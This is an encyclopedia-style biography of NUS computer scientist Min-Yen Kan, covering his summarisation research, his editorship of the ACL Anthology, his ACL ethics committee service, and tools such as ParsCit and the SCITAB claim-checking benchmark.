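# Min-Yen Kan: computer scientist in scholarly language processing and digital libraries

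## Training at Columbia and career at the National University of Singapore

Min-Yen Kan (靳民彦) is a computer scientist who builds software that reads, summarises and checks documents, especially scientific papers. He is an associate professor at the National University of Singapore (NUS) and vice dean for undergraduate studies in its School of Computing, where he leads the Web, Information Retrieval / Natural Language Processing Group (WING). From 2008 to 2018 he ran the ACL Anthology, the free online archive of papers in his field.

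Kan works on natural language processing (NLP), information retrieval (IR) and digital libraries. NLP is the study and building of software that analyses or produces human language. IR is the study of how to find relevant documents or facts in large collections; web search engines are its most familiar product. A digital library is an organised online collection of documents with tools for searching and using it. Many of Kan's recent papers also concern large language models (LLMs), AI models that learn from large amounts of text to generate and analyse language.

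Kan earned his bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees in computer science at Columbia University in New York. He received them in 1996, 1998 and 2002, according to the National University of Singapore's profile *KAN Min-Yen*, though WING's profile of him gives 2000 for the master's. His dissertation is titled *Automatic text summarization as applied to information retrieval: using indicative and informative summaries*. Kan named Kathleen McKeown and Judith Klavans as its directors in a 2004 notice to the LINGUIST List, a mailing list for linguists. Both co-authored most of the research behind the dissertation.

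The title ends with the main distinction, between indicative and informative summaries. An indicative summary describes what a document is about, as a library catalogue entry does, so that a reader can decide whether to open it. An informative summary conveys the document's content and can sometimes replace it. Kan criticized the ranked list of links that search engines return, and he wanted to give searchers both kinds of summary alongside it.

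### Cutting a text into topics

To summarise a document topic by topic, a program first has to find where each topic begins and ends. In *Linear Segmentation and Segment Significance* (1998), Kan, Klavans and McKeown proposed a way to do this for short news articles. Their program, Segmenter, relies on writers' tendency to introduce new words when they start a topic and stop using them when they leave it.

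Segmenter begins by collecting the noun phrases and pronouns in the article and discarding any that occur only once. It counts "red wine" as "wine", unless another phrase such as "white wine" also turns up. Next it joins nearby repeats of a term into a "link". How far apart the repeats may lie depends on the kind of term. A proper name usually keeps the same referent over a long stretch, so the program allows a wide gap, whereas "she" may soon be somebody else. Each paragraph then gets a score according to where it stands in relation to the link:

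| Kind of term | Link starts here | Link ended in the paragraph before | Link continues here | Sentences allowed between repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper noun phrase | +10 | +8 | −3 | 8 |
| Common noun phrase | +10 | +8 | −3 | 4 |
| Pronoun | +1 | +13 | −1 | 0 |

A high score suggests a new topic. A pronoun at the start of a link adds almost nothing to the score because it usually refers to someone the writer has already introduced.

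Take "wine" in the paper's sample article. One link starts in paragraph 2 and continues in paragraph 3, and a second starts in paragraph 7 and continues in paragraph 8. Paragraph 2 therefore scores +10, paragraph 3 scores −3, paragraph 4 scores +8 (the link has just ended), and paragraphs 7 and 8 score +10 and −3. These add up to 22. Segmenter now spreads −22 evenly over the paragraphs that have nothing to do with either link, so that the scores for "wine" sum to zero. (The figure in the paper has 12 here, apparently a slip in the arithmetic.)

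The program repeats this for every term and adds up the scores for each paragraph. Because of the balancing step, there is no need to pick a threshold. A positive total marks the start of a new segment, and a negative total marks a continuation. In short articles, several paragraphs in a row often have positive totals although there is only one real break, so Segmenter keeps only the highest.

Kan and his co-authors trained and tested the method on 20 articles, 15 from the *Wall Street Journal* and five from *The Economist*. At least four people marked the topic breaks in each article, and the majority view was the answer key. Of the breaks Segmenter placed, 42.6% matched the key (precision), and it found 39.6% of the key's breaks (recall). TextTiling, an earlier program by Marti Hearst, had 25.8% precision and 29.8% recall. Random guessing with the correct number of breaks would get 32%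 on both measures. Segmenter was a clear improvement overall, but it did worse than guessing on the five *Economist* articles.

The human judges averaged only 62.4% precision against their own majority opinion. Their agreement on where topics change, corrected for chance, was 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kan and colleagues thought this low agreement explained why both programs scored lower than in other published tests. It also limits the conclusions that can be drawn from the comparison, as does the small sample of twenty articles.

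A companion program, Segnifier, rated the segments and labeled each one by function. It rated a segment as important if its noun phrases recurred in many other segments, whereas information retrieval usually gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Highly rated segments near the beginning or end of the article were labeled "summary". Opening or closing segments that named somebody who appeared nowhere else were labeled "anecdotal", on the theory that journalists like to open with a person. All other segments were labeled "support". When the team fed these labels into a program for picking out key sentences, recall rose from 39% to 42% and precision fell by 3%. They accepted the lower precision because later processing could remove the unwanted sentences.

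Columbia patented the method as McKeown, Klavans and Kan's *Method and system for topical segmentation, segment significance and segment function*. The patent covers the whole sequence of extracting terms, linking them, scoring paragraphs and balancing the scores to zero. According to Justia, it was filed on 12 April 1999 and granted on 29 October 2002 as US 6,473,730, with Columbia's trustees as owners. Google Patents now lists it as expired.

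### Centrifuser and the librarians

Centrifuser, the system at the centre of the dissertation, takes the first ten or twenty results of a search and summarises them together. In *Using Librarian Techniques in Automatic Text Summarization for Information Retrieval*, Kan and Klavans (2002) drew eight strategies from the way librarians interview readers and write subject guides, and built six of them into the program. For example, a reader who asks for "information on high blood pressure" may want one particular statistic, and a good librarian will find this out by mentioning the subtopics available. Centrifuser imitates this with a row of links to broader and narrower topics at the top of the page.

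An informative extract appears below the links. To build the extract, Centrifuser groups similar sentences from the most common subtopics and takes one from each group, which avoids the repetition of stringing together summaries of ten similar documents. The indicative part comes last, with a few bullet points on how the documents differ.

The indicative part was the more original, and Kan, McKeown and Klavans describe how it works in *Applying Natural Language Generation to Indicative Summarization*. Centrifuser uses section headings to turn each document into a tree of topics and subtopics. It compares this tree with a composite tree, built beforehand from many documents of the same type, that records how common each topic is. In consumer articles about diseases, for example, "Symptoms" has a typicality of 0.95 out of 1.

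Centrifuser then finds the topic in each document's tree that most closely matches the user's query. It treats topics beneath that one as relevant, unless they are so many levels down that they are too intricate for the query. Topics elsewhere in the tree are irrelevant. Centrifuser divides the relevant topics into typical and rare ones, then uses the proportions of each kind of topic to assign the document to one of seven categories. A document is "atypical" if more than half of its topics are rare. It is "deep" if more than half are too intricate, as a text on surgical treatments would be for the query "angina". Centrifuser describes each category that contains any documents, starting with the most typical, and mentions oddities such as unusual length or a large number of figures.

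Kan and Klavans tested the system with families of hospital patients. Thirteen groups compared it with Google, Yahoo! and About.com, a site where human experts wrote the guides, with the identity of each site disguised. About.com scored highest on every question. Centrifuser did as well as Google or better, and about as well as Yahoo!, whose directory depended on human editors. None of these differences was statistically significant. The researchers had dropped two of the thirteen groups for not understanding Centrifuser's interface, an exclusion that favored Centrifuser in a test of usability.

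The team first looked at 82 library catalogue summaries of books on consumer health to find out what an indicative summary should contain. All of them mentioned the topic, 37% mentioned types of content such as figures and tables, 18% gave the book's purpose and 17% its intended audience. A program that only copies sentences from a document will miss much of this, since a book may never state whom it is for.

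However, catalogue summaries were limited as models because they averaged 2.4 sentences and described each book in isolation. In *Using the Annotated Bibliography as a Resource for Indicative Summarization*, Kan, Klavans and McKeown therefore turned to annotated bibliographies, reading lists whose compiler adds a short description of each item. These descriptions are longer than catalogue summaries, and some compare items. Because the list has a theme, such as medieval arms and armour, each entry also resembles a summary written in answer to a query.

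The team gathered 2,000 entries from 64 web pages, taking at most 50 from any one page, and labelled 100 of them by hand for 24 kinds of information. Four of the five writing guides they consulted recommended naming the audience, but only 12% of the entries did so. No entry repeated the title of the work, presumably because the reference just above already gave it.

### Posts in Singapore

Kan joined the National University of Singapore (NUS) in December 2002, according to his note on the university's *Posters and Foils since 2003* page, and has stayed there since. An older version of his CV dates his associate professorship from 2009. His administrative work has mostly concerned teaching. His home page lists him as an assistant dean in the undergraduate studies division from 2016 to 2022 and as vice dean since 2023. From 2018 to 2021 he was also deputy director of the research office at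 ALSET, the university's institute for learning sciences and educational technology, where he oversaw research budgets of more than SGD 350,000. From 2011 to 2018 he was assistant director of what is now the Smart Systems Institute. He teaches courses on natural language processing and recommendation systems.

### WING

Kan does most of his research at WING, and its students are often the first authors of its papers. His archive page, *Invited Talks*, lists eight doctoral students in 2025, with interests ranging from discourse structure to misleading online content. It also lists more than 100 alumni, over 40 of them postgraduates. One of the alumni, Xiangnan He, finished his doctorate in 2016 and is now a professor at the University of Science and Technology of China. Another, Tao Chen, finished the same year and joined Google as a research engineer.

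In a recruitment notice for 2026, WING sought researchers in AI for science, the social and ethical alignment of LLMs (making their behaviour fit social and moral norms), and fact checking. Kan's list of grants includes projects on related topics. He led one on extracting information from scholarly documents from 2021 to 2023 (SGD 217,000) and another on summarising scientific documents from 2024 to 2025 (SGD 241,000). Two further grants of SGD 100,000 each funded work on checking health claims on social media against science and on generating the notes that add context to misleading posts.

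The group's newest award came in March 2026, when NUS Computing (2026) announced that six of its academics, including Kan, had won grants under the Singapore Global AI Visiting Professorship. This government scheme pairs local researchers with leading AI scientists, many of them from abroad. Kan's partner is Diyi Yang, an assistant professor at Stanford University. Their project, "Evaluating and Building Socially Intelligent Foundation Models", runs from 2026 to 2028 with SGD 3.6 million, about fifteen times the next largest grant that Kan lists as principal investigator. The only larger grant he lists is SGD 6.1 million for a search centre between 2010 and 2015, on which he was co-principal investigator.

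A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks, and LLMs are the best-known kind. In *WING Receives Singapore AIVP Funding for Socially Intelligent Foundation Models*, Kan divides social intelligence into cognitive, situational and behavioural intelligence, and says the aim is to create models that are "socially aware and human-centered". Kan's partnership with Yang began before the funding. dblp's *Min-Yen Kan*, a bibliography of his computer science papers, lists a 2023 paper by Minzhi Li, Kan, Yang and others on dividing data labelling between people and LLMs.

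The project's first public event was to be CIVIC-AI, a workshop in Singapore scheduled for 13 and 14 July 2026, according to WING's *CIVIC-AI* announcement. The organisers, WING and Yang's SALT Lab, planned a first day on social intelligence, with a keynote by Yang on collaboration between people and AI, and a second on AI agents and the future of work in Singapore, with talks by Yang and Kan. The agenda included questions about how culture and policy shape the way a society takes up AI, which jobs AI will replace or assist, who bears the cost, and what value remains distinctively human once machines can do much of the knowledge work. The Ministry of Manpower supported the workshop alongside the digital ministry that funds the grant, which suggests that the government's interest extends to the labour market.

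### Honours

Kan's earliest listed prize is the Paul Michelman Award, which he received in October 2000 for service to the computer science department. In 2011 his team came first in a summarisation contest at the Text Analysis Conference on ROUGE scores, which automatically measure how far the wording of a machine's summary overlaps with that of summaries by people. The National University of Singapore also credits him with the Vannevar Bush Best Paper Award at the 2012 Joint Conference on Digital Libraries and a best paper award that it dates to the 2019 Conference on Information and Knowledge Management, but it doesn't name the winning papers. It lists, without dates, distinguished service awards from the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main scholarly society for NLP, and senior membership of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The ACM has also named him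 a distinguished speaker.

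## The ACL Anthology and service to the research community

Kan's longest service to his field was editing the ACL Anthology. The archive covers NLP and the closely related field of computational linguistics. It includes papers from the ACL's own conferences and journals and from those of many other organisations. It now holds about 128,600 papers from 515 conferences, workshops and journals, the oldest from 1952.

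NLP researchers publish mostly at conferences and workshops, and many of the older proceedings are long out of print. Before the Anthology existed, researchers who wanted to check whether someone had already tried an idea needed a good library or a colleague who owned the proceedings. Now they can read the papers online without a subscription. Completeness also matters because researchers use the papers as data, for example to see which topics are becoming more or less popular, and missing volumes would skew the counts.

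### From scanned books to a database

Steven Bird, a computational linguist, proposed the Anthology at the ACL's 2001 conference, after the society asked for ideas to mark its 40th anniversary. Within a year, institutions and individuals gave more than US$50,000 to digitise two decades of papers, according to *The ACL Anthology Reference Corpus* (Bird, Dale and colleagues, 2008). The archive opened in 2002 with 3,100 papers. Older material had to be tracked down, and on its *Credits* page the Anthology thanks more than 30 people who gave up out-of-print volumes for "destructive scanning", which usually means cutting a book apart to scan its pages.

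Bird ran the Anthology until 2007, Kan took over in 2008, and Matt Post has directed it since 2019. When Kan started, the archive held more than 13,600 papers and was growing by about 1,100 a year, as Kan wrote in *2008Q3 Reports* (2008). Ten years later it was adding about 4,000 a year.

Kan inherited a site made up of static web pages. In *2010Q3 Reports* (2010), he described plans to move its records into a database, with US$3,000 from the ACL's executive committee. By the time of *2012Q3 Reports* (2012), a test version of the new site was running beside the old one. It had a page for each author and a search with filters. The Anthology had also begun to accept datasets, software and slides as well as papers, and to let authors submit corrections.

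Kan expected to retire the old site within a year, but when he left, the Anthology was still split between two web addresses, one for the PDFs and one for information about papers, authors and venues. The new director complained in ACL's *2019Q1 Reports* (2019) that the split caused problems with Google Scholar.

### How a conference's papers reached the archive

The editor's job was largely clerical. In *ACL Anthology Editor Workload*, a page on the Anthology's wiki, Kan (2018) listed the tasks for each conference or workshop and how long each took.

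Kan began by assigning identifiers, which took about ten minutes. In P00-1004, for example, "P" stands for the ACL's main conference, "00" for the year 2000, and "1004" for the fourth paper, because numbering started at 1001. Meanwhile, authors uploaded the final versions of accepted papers to START, the software that ACL conferences used to manage submissions. START bundled the PDFs with the titles, names and abstracts that they had typed in. Scripts then numbered the pages, assembled the proceedings with a table of contents and an author index, and produced a bibliographic record for each paper. The records were then converted into the Anthology's own XML format, which labels text so that programs can read it. Journals, and conferences that didn't use START, needed more work by hand.

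In the next and slowest step, Kan uploaded the bundle, loaded the records into the database, generated the citation files and updated the search index. He allowed three hours for this, but contributors often misnamed files or sent incorrectly formatted records, and a bad batch could take several hours to fix. Accents and multi-part surnames also needed checking. He then filed the copyright notices (10 minutes), registered permanent links for papers from the ACL's own events (30 minutes) and announced the new papers to the Anthology's mailing group (15 minutes). About 50 times a year, he added a poster, posted a correction or made some other change after publication.

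Kan estimated that the whole job took four to six hours a week, not counting software development, for about 75 venues a year. The times he gave for the separate steps add up to roughly four hours per venue, or nearly six hours a week. The work came in bursts, when several conferences delivered their papers at once. By July 2018 the archive had about 45,000 papers and received about 4,500 hits a day.

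### Weak points and the 2019 rebuild

NUS hosted the Anthology for free until the spring of 2017, when it moved to Saarland University in Germany. *The ACL Anthology* (Gildea, Kan and colleagues, 2018) reported that the site's software depended on a version of the programming language Ruby so old that the operating system's suppliers had dropped it. The maintainers had put off upgrading because they feared introducing bugs, but outdated software also has security holes that nobody fixes. An intruder could have used the site to spread malicious code to a large part of the field, although it stored no personal data worth stealing.

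The shortage of people was harder to solve. Volunteers joined and left unpredictably, taking their knowledge with them, and the project relied on the editor for continuity. Gildea and colleagues acknowledged that the editor was therefore a potential "single point of failure". They were improving the documentation and packaging the site so that any university could run a copy. The ACL was also considering commercial help. The team accepted that this might suit daily operations, but wanted volunteers who cared about the papers to continue the development.

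In 2018, the two volunteers who looked after the Saarland server were about to leave, possibly with no technical staff to replace them, according to ACL's *2018Q3 Reports* (2018). ACL president Marti Hearst set up an advisory board, with Kan as a member, to find a new editor by the end of the year. Kan had used Hearst's TextTiling program as a benchmark for his Segmenter twenty years earlier.

Under Post, the team dropped the database and went back to static pages. *Two Decades of the ACL Anthology* (Bollmann, Schneider and colleagues, 2023), which Post co-wrote, describes the new system. The XML files are now the master copy of the records, and a program turns them into about 165,000 web pages in just over two minutes. The public server only has to deliver finished files, so there is much less to maintain. Anyone can build a copy of the site on a laptop in about nine minutes.

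The Anthology's records and code are on GitHub, where anyone can propose a correction. By late 2023, people outside the team had submitted about 1,000 corrections ready to merge and requested about 1,000 more. Three other archives have reused the code, including one for research on threats to water supplies.

Because of its simpler design, the site now relies on a Google search tool that can be slow to pick up new papers and doesn't work where Google is blocked, as in China. The rebuild also didn't solve the shortage of people. Bollmann and colleagues rarely saw new volunteers contribute features, which they attributed partly to poor documentation. Since 2021 the ACL has paid assistants for about 20 hours a month to help add papers.

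The Anthology's growth has also made it harder to tell authors apart. Several researchers are called Yang Liu, for instance, and volunteers had to separate them by hand. In January 2026 the Anthology introduced author pages that use ORCID, a system of unique identifiers for researchers.

### The archive as research data

Researchers had been testing software on papers from the Anthology for years, but each team picked its own subset, so nobody could compare the results. Kan led a project with colleagues at five other universities to fix this. Their ACL Anthology Reference Corpus, released in 2008, is a fixed set of 10,921 papers from the archive as of February 2007. It contains the PDFs, their text, and a record of each paper's title, authors, venue and year. Researchers can use it to test programs that extract the title and authors from a paper's first page, since the corpus includes the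 correct answers.

The text was the weak part. The team used free software to extract it from the PDFs and left out 476 papers that yielded no text. The remaining text ranged from clean to completely garbled, and the garbling often occurred because a PDF encoded its fonts in a non-standard way.

Citations within the corpus also give a limited picture of who influenced whom, because only about a quarter of the 152,546 references in its papers point to other papers in the corpus. A second version followed in March 2016, with text processed by software derived from the work of Kan's group.

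The ACL OCL corpus, a much larger successor, contains 73,285 papers published between 1952 and September 2022. Kan was the last of five authors on the paper that presented it, *The ACL OCL Corpus* (Rohatgi, Qin and colleagues, 2023). The team divided the text into sections and paragraphs, extracted 210,000 figures, and linked the papers to Semantic Scholar, a large academic search engine that supplies citation counts from outside the archive. Researchers can compare these with counts from within the archive to see a paper's standing inside and outside NLP. A 2003 method for tuning translation software, for example, ranks ninth by citations within the archive but only 39th on Semantic Scholar.

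The authors used the corpus to track what NLP researchers work on. Conference websites gave them the topics of 2,545 recent papers, sorted into 21 categories, and they trained a language model on these to label the rest. They then followed each topic's share of the papers from 2000 to 2021:

- Syntax, which here includes labelling parts of speech and working out sentence structure, fell from 20% to 2%, the steepest drop.
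- Computational social science rose from 1% to 10%, the largest gain.
- Machine translation peaked at about 19% in the 2010s and then declined.
- Ethics first appeared as a topic in 2016 and remained small.

The model's topic labels were correct for only 69% of the papers in its test set, so small changes in these figures mean little. It was also trained only on papers published since 2020 and may be less accurate on older ones. Still, labelling mistakes alone are unlikely to explain a tenfold fall in syntax.

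The text extraction remains imperfect too. Rohatgi and colleagues checked 21 papers by hand and found missing section names, merged paragraphs and footnotes mixed into the main text. Tables and equations came out badly. They hoped eventually to build text extraction into the Anthology itself.

### Conferences, a journal and the ACL's information services

Kan was the ACL's first information officer, an elected post he held from 2012 to 2015. He ran the society's elections, arranged backups of old conference websites and worked on updating the main site. According to ACL's *2015Q3 Reports* (2015), the officer set policy for the Anthology, the website and the wiki but did not run them day to day. Kan was also the Anthology's editor, so in its case there was little separation between the two roles.

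Kan and Regina Barzilay of MIT were programme co-chairs of the ACL's 2017 conference, responsible for selecting its papers. In 2018 he and two colleagues held the same position at the Joint Conference on Digital Libraries. He was general co-chair of LREC-COLING in May 2024 with Nicoletta Calzolari, who had donated old volumes to the Anthology. The event combined two large conferences, one on language data and its evaluation and the other on computational linguistics. Kan is also surveys editor of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR), where he handles articles that review a whole area of work.

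### The ACL Ethics Committee

The ACL set up its Ethics Committee in October 2021 and appointed Kan, Karën Fort and Yulia Tsvetkov as the first co-chairs, one from each of the society's three regions. Kan's five-year term runs to the end of 2026, and his current co-chairs are Aurélie Névéol and Zhijing Jin. The ACL asked the committee to write guidelines for handling ethical concerns, tell members how to report them, keep procedures consistent across conferences, and publish teaching material on the limits and social effects of language technology. A separate committee handles plagiarism and reviewers who use LLMs to write their reviews.

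Ethics chairs at each conference handle individual papers. Kan was one of three at the ACL's main conference in 2021, shortly before the committee was formed. Of 247 papers flagged, 195 went through ethics review, according to the ACL Ethics Committee's *Ethics Committee Chairs Metadata at CL/NLP Conferences*. The chairs accepted 28 on condition that the authors made changes and rejected none on ethical grounds. In 2020, the ethics chairs at EMNLP, another large NLP conference, rejected six of 15 papers, but the organisers had brought the chairs in only after ordinary reviewing was over. The 2021 figures suggest that early ethics review mostly leads to revisions and rarely to rejection. Kan and Fort also wrote part of the guidance that ethics reviewers now use.

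The committee's 2025 tutorial, held in Vienna on 27 July, taught researchers when to flag a paper for ethics review and how to write an ethical considerations section. Kan was one of its ten authors. Participants worked in groups on invented abstracts, each with problems that ethics chairs often see. *ACL 2025 Ethics Tutorial* (Benotti, Ducel et al., 2025) lists nine of these, including facial recognition, collecting data from social media, gathering language data from protected groups, exaggerated claims about LLMs and autism, and experiments that show people medical myths written by an LLM.

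Each group first put its criticisms on a single slide, which the other groups read in silence. It then reconsidered its abstract using the other groups' slides or further abstracts, and presented its findings to the room. The exercise grew out of a smaller 2023 tutorial that drew about 20 people. The organisers have published the abstracts, slides and instructions under a licence that lets anyone adapt them for a class.

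## Software that reads scientific papers and checks claims

Much of Kan's research is in scholarly document processing, the use of NLP to extract, link, summarise or check information in scientific papers. The tasks range from splitting a bibliography entry into its parts to judging whether a table of results supports the authors' claims about it.

### Splitting a reference into its parts

A search engine for papers can count citations only if it can identify the paper each reference cites. Journals have different rules for ordering and punctuating references, and authors follow them inconsistently. A comma may separate the title from the journal name or be part of the title.

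ParsCit, a free program that Kan wrote with Isaac Councill and C. Lee Giles, begins with the plain text of a paper. It searches for headings that look like the start of a reference list and takes the last one it finds. It then cuts the list into separate references with the help of markers such as square brackets, as *Citation Data-set for Machine Learning Citation Styles and Entity Extraction* (2018) explains. Finally, it gives every word in a reference one of 13 labels. The correct labels for the reference to the ParsCit paper itself are:

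| Words | Label for each word |
|---|---|
| Councill IG, Giles CL, Kan MY | author |
| (2008) | date |
| Parscit: an open-source CRF reference string parsing package. | title |
| In: LREC, | book title |
| vol 8, | volume |
| pp 661–667 | pages |

ParsCit labels each word using 23 hand-designed features. These include the word's capitalization, punctuation, length, position, and first and last few characters. Other features are based on whether the word appears in lists of surnames, first names, months, places or publishers.

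The features go into a conditional random field (CRF), a statistical model that scores a whole sequence of labels at once. If X is the reference and Y is one possible way of labelling it, the model gives Y the probability

p(Y | X) = ∏ᵢ φ(yᵢ₋₁, yᵢ, X) ÷ Σ ∏ᵢ φ(y′ᵢ₋₁, y′ᵢ, X)

Here φ is a score for how well label yᵢ suits word i, given the label of the previous word, and it is learned from labelled examples. The denominator sums over every possible labelling Y′ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The "8" in the example could be part of a date or a page number on its own, but after "vol" it is almost certainly a volume number.

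In *ParsCit*, Councill, Giles and Kan (2008) tested the program on three collections of references and reported that it compared well with earlier work. Programs that learn from examples have an advantage in this task. In one comparison that *Citation Data-set* quotes, their average recall was 0.66, against 0.22 for programs that don't learn from examples, and precision was almost equal.

ParsCit's weak point was its hand-made features. About a quarter of them come from lists of names and places, which go out of date and don't carry over well to other languages or disciplines. In *Neural ParsCit* (2018), Prasad, Kaur and Kan therefore replaced the hand-made features with ones that a neural network learns.

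Neural ParsCit first turns each word into a list of numbers, a "word embedding", so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The team trained one set of embeddings on 4.3 million references from the ACM's digital library, in which "proceedings" and "Proc" got similar numbers. A ready-made set, trained on Google News, covered ordinary English. Next, an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of what it has already processed, reads each word character by character and can pick up patterns such as four digits for a year. Two more LSTMs then process the whole reference, one forwards and one backwards. The backwards pass helps because later words can be clues to earlier ones, as when a volume number suggests that the words before it are a book title. Finally, a CRF picks the best sequence of labels, as in the old program.

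Prasad and colleagues added these parts one at a time and tested each version on Cora, a standard set of 500 computer science references. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall into a score out of 100. A one-way LSTM with the ACM embeddings scored 80.4. Adding the Google News embeddings raised the score to 85.1. The character-level network brought no overall gain, but processing in both directions raised the score to 88.4, and putting the CRF back on top raised it to 95.7.

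So the largest single improvement came from the CRF, which the old program already had. The CRF probably helped so much because labelled data was scarce. When the team trained the network on 14,000 references with automatically collected labels, adding the CRF raised its score only from 95.5 to 95.8.

The final comparison between the two programs used Cora and two larger collections:

| Test data | References | Average over words: old → neural | Average over fields: old → neural |
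|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 500 | 95.7 → 96.1 | 88.8 → 91.4 |
| Cora plus other English references | 1,053 | 95.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 92.1 |
| The same plus Italian, French and German | 1,197 | 95.5 → 96.5 | 90.5 → 92.8 |

The average over fields rose more because the neural version is better at rare fields, and this average gives "publisher" as much weight as "author", although far fewer words belong to it. On Cora, for example, the score for publishers rose from 82 to 92. Most words in a reference belong to authors and titles, which the old program already handled well.

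The slight loss on the mixed English collection came largely from references that name a book's editors between the chapter title and the book title. Neural ParsCit had learned that titles tend to follow people's names, so it labelled the book title as another title. About 15 such references came from the humanities. The error went away when the team added humanities references in other languages, which had more examples of this pattern.

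The program translated those foreign references into English with Google Translate, then mapped the labels back, which works only if the translation keeps the fields in order. Both versions still made similar mistakes on foreign words. Even so, Neural ParsCit was early in using neural networks. It was the only deep learning tool among the open-source parsers listed in *Machine Learning vs. Rules and Out-of-the-Box vs. Retrained* (2018).

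### Recommending papers to researchers

Software can use data on which papers cite which to suggest reading. Kan worked on this from 2010 with Kazunari Sugiyama, then a postdoctoral researcher at WING. Their system builds a profile of a researcher's interests from the papers that person has written and the work those papers cite. It represents the profile and each candidate paper as a list of numbers, and recommends the papers whose lists are closest to the profile's.

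The quality of the recommendations therefore depends on how well the numbers represent each candidate paper. Sugiyama and Kan used both the candidate's own text and the papers that cite it. They reasoned that a later paper often sums up the main points of the work it cites, and that a citation is a kind of endorsement. But many papers have few citations, and new ones have none.

In *Exploiting Potential Citation Papers in Scholarly Paper Recommendation* (2013), Sugiyama and Kan filled this gap with "potential citation papers", which could plausibly have cited the candidate but didn't. They found these papers by collaborative filtering, which shops use to suggest books to a customer based on what people with similar purchases have bought. Here papers take the place of both the customers and the books. Most papers don't cite most others, so the table of citations is nearly empty. The method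 therefore first fills in the blanks with estimated similarities. This worked better than using the recorded citations alone.

Sugiyama and Kan also tested which sections of a paper describe it best. They reported that the most accurate version of their system used the full text of each candidate paper and gave extra weight to the conclusion. It significantly outperformed earlier systems on two standard measures, nDCG and MRR. nDCG is higher when relevant papers appear nearer the top of the list. MRR depends only on the position of the first relevant paper: the score is 1 if that paper comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, averaged over all users.

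The method could go wrong when a candidate's topic lay within a single discipline, because the potential citation papers it found were skewed. In a longer journal version, Sugiyama and Kan addressed this by adapting the choice of similar papers to each case, and accuracy improved again. Both measures score relevance to a researcher's known interests, so they don't show whether the system helps people discover work outside those interests.

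### Summarising a paper through its citations

From 2014, Kan helped to organise CL-SciSumm, a series of shared tasks, which are public contests in which research teams attempt the same problem on the same data. Teams had to summarise a paper using later papers that show what other researchers took from it, whereas an abstract presents a paper as its authors saw it when they wrote it.

Each item in the data consists of one "reference paper" and at least ten papers that cite it. The organisers have already marked the sentences that contain the citations, known as "citances". As *The CL-SciSumm Shared Task 2018* (2019) sets out, the contestants' software then has up to three jobs:

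- **Task 1A:** find the passage in the reference paper that each citance refers to. It may be part of a sentence or as many as five sentences in a row.
- **Task 1B:** say which facet of the paper the passage belongs to, from a fixed list.
- **Task 2 (optional):** write a summary of up to 250 words from the passages found.

The ParsCit papers can illustrate both tasks, although they come from outside the contest. Prasad and colleagues describe ParsCit as a CRF program that labels each word of a reference. For Task 1A, a system should trace this description to the sentence in the 2008 abstract about the trained CRF at the core of the program. For Task 1B, it should classify that sentence as method.

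Scoring for Task 1A counts the sentences that a system's answer shares with the passage chosen by human annotators. Scoring for Task 1B counts correct facets, but the result depends on finding the right passage first. From 2017, the organisers also used ROUGE, which compares wording, to score Task 1A and the summaries. They compared each summary with the paper's abstract, a human annotator's summary, and a "community summary" put together from the cited passages.

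*Overview and Results* (2019), on the following year's contest, names the two versions of ROUGE in use. ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of neighbouring words that a machine's summary shares with a human's. If the human summary has "the parser labels each word" and the machine's has "the parser labels every word", two of the four pairs match, "the parser" and "parser labels". ROUGE-SU4 also counts single words and pairs with up to four words between them, which gives 10 matches out of 15. Changing "each" to "every" therefore lowers the ROUGE-2 score by half and the ROUGE-SU4 score by a third, even though the two sentences mean the same. The scores are useful for ranking systems on the same data, but a low score doesn't prove that a summary is bad, and a summary with one crucial word wrong can still score well.

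In 2016, fifteen teams from six countries signed up for the contest and ten submitted results, according to *Joint Workshop on Bibliometric-enhanced Information Retrieval and Natural Language Processing* (2017). Microsoft Research Asia sponsored the next round.

### Checking claims against tables

A citation shows what one researcher thinks another has found, but checking whether the finding holds requires looking at the data, which in many fields is in tables. Most earlier datasets for testing automatic fact-checkers used only text as evidence, with claims that members of the public were paid to write. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023) built a harder test, *SCITAB*, from sentences that scientists had written about their own tables.

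The team started with 1,301 descriptions of tables in computer science papers, from which a graduate student picked out 872 claims about the results. Published papers contain few claims known to be false, so the team used InstructGPT, an early LLM from OpenAI, to reverse the meaning of each claim with as few changes as possible. Larger changes could have let a model spot the false claims by their style. InstructGPT also wrote 900 candidates for a third category, claims that sound relevant but that the table can neither confirm nor refute.

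Twelve computer science students then checked the claims, two to each claim, and two authors resolved the problems. The finished set has 1,225 claims, of which 37% are supported, 34% are refuted and 29% are labelled "not enough info".

One claim is about how far a result exceeds random chance. To check it, a reader must learn from the caption that "Prod." stands for productivity, find the right cell (57.5%), know that chance is 50% here, and subtract to get 7.5 percentage points. In a sample of 100 claims, checking a claim took 4.76 steps on average and 11 at most.

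Lu and colleagues gave the test to a range of models, once with only the supported and refuted claims and once with all three categories. These were the F1 scores in 2023, with no worked examples given to the models:

| | Two categories | Three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Best open-source model | 63.6 (Vicuna-7B) | 38.1 (Flan-T5-XL) |
| InstructGPT | 68.4 | 41.4 |
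| GPT-4 | 78.2 | 64.8 |
| Human | 92.4 | 84.7 |

The abstract's statement that every model except GPT-4 did barely better than guessing fits most of the three-category scores, but InstructGPT was 18 points above chance with two categories. The human figures are rough because they come from one trained annotator, who checked 40 claims for the first column and 60 for the second.

The "not enough info" category caused the most trouble, and the two OpenAI models made opposite mistakes with it. InstructGPT often chose it when the table had enough information to judge the claim, while GPT-4 tended to call claims true or false when the table didn't. GPT-4's mistake is more dangerous in a fact-checker because it gives the user a confident verdict that the table doesn't support.

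Two popular ways of improving a model's reasoning didn't help much. Asking GPT-4 to explain its steps before answering slightly lowered its score. Having a model write a short Python program to do the arithmetic gave a two-category score of 63.8, lower than InstructGPT's score without a program. The team examined 50 errors made with the Python method and found that half came from taking numbers from the wrong cells, 22% from vague wording, such as a claim that one method is "significantly better" than another, and only 20% from incorrect calculation.

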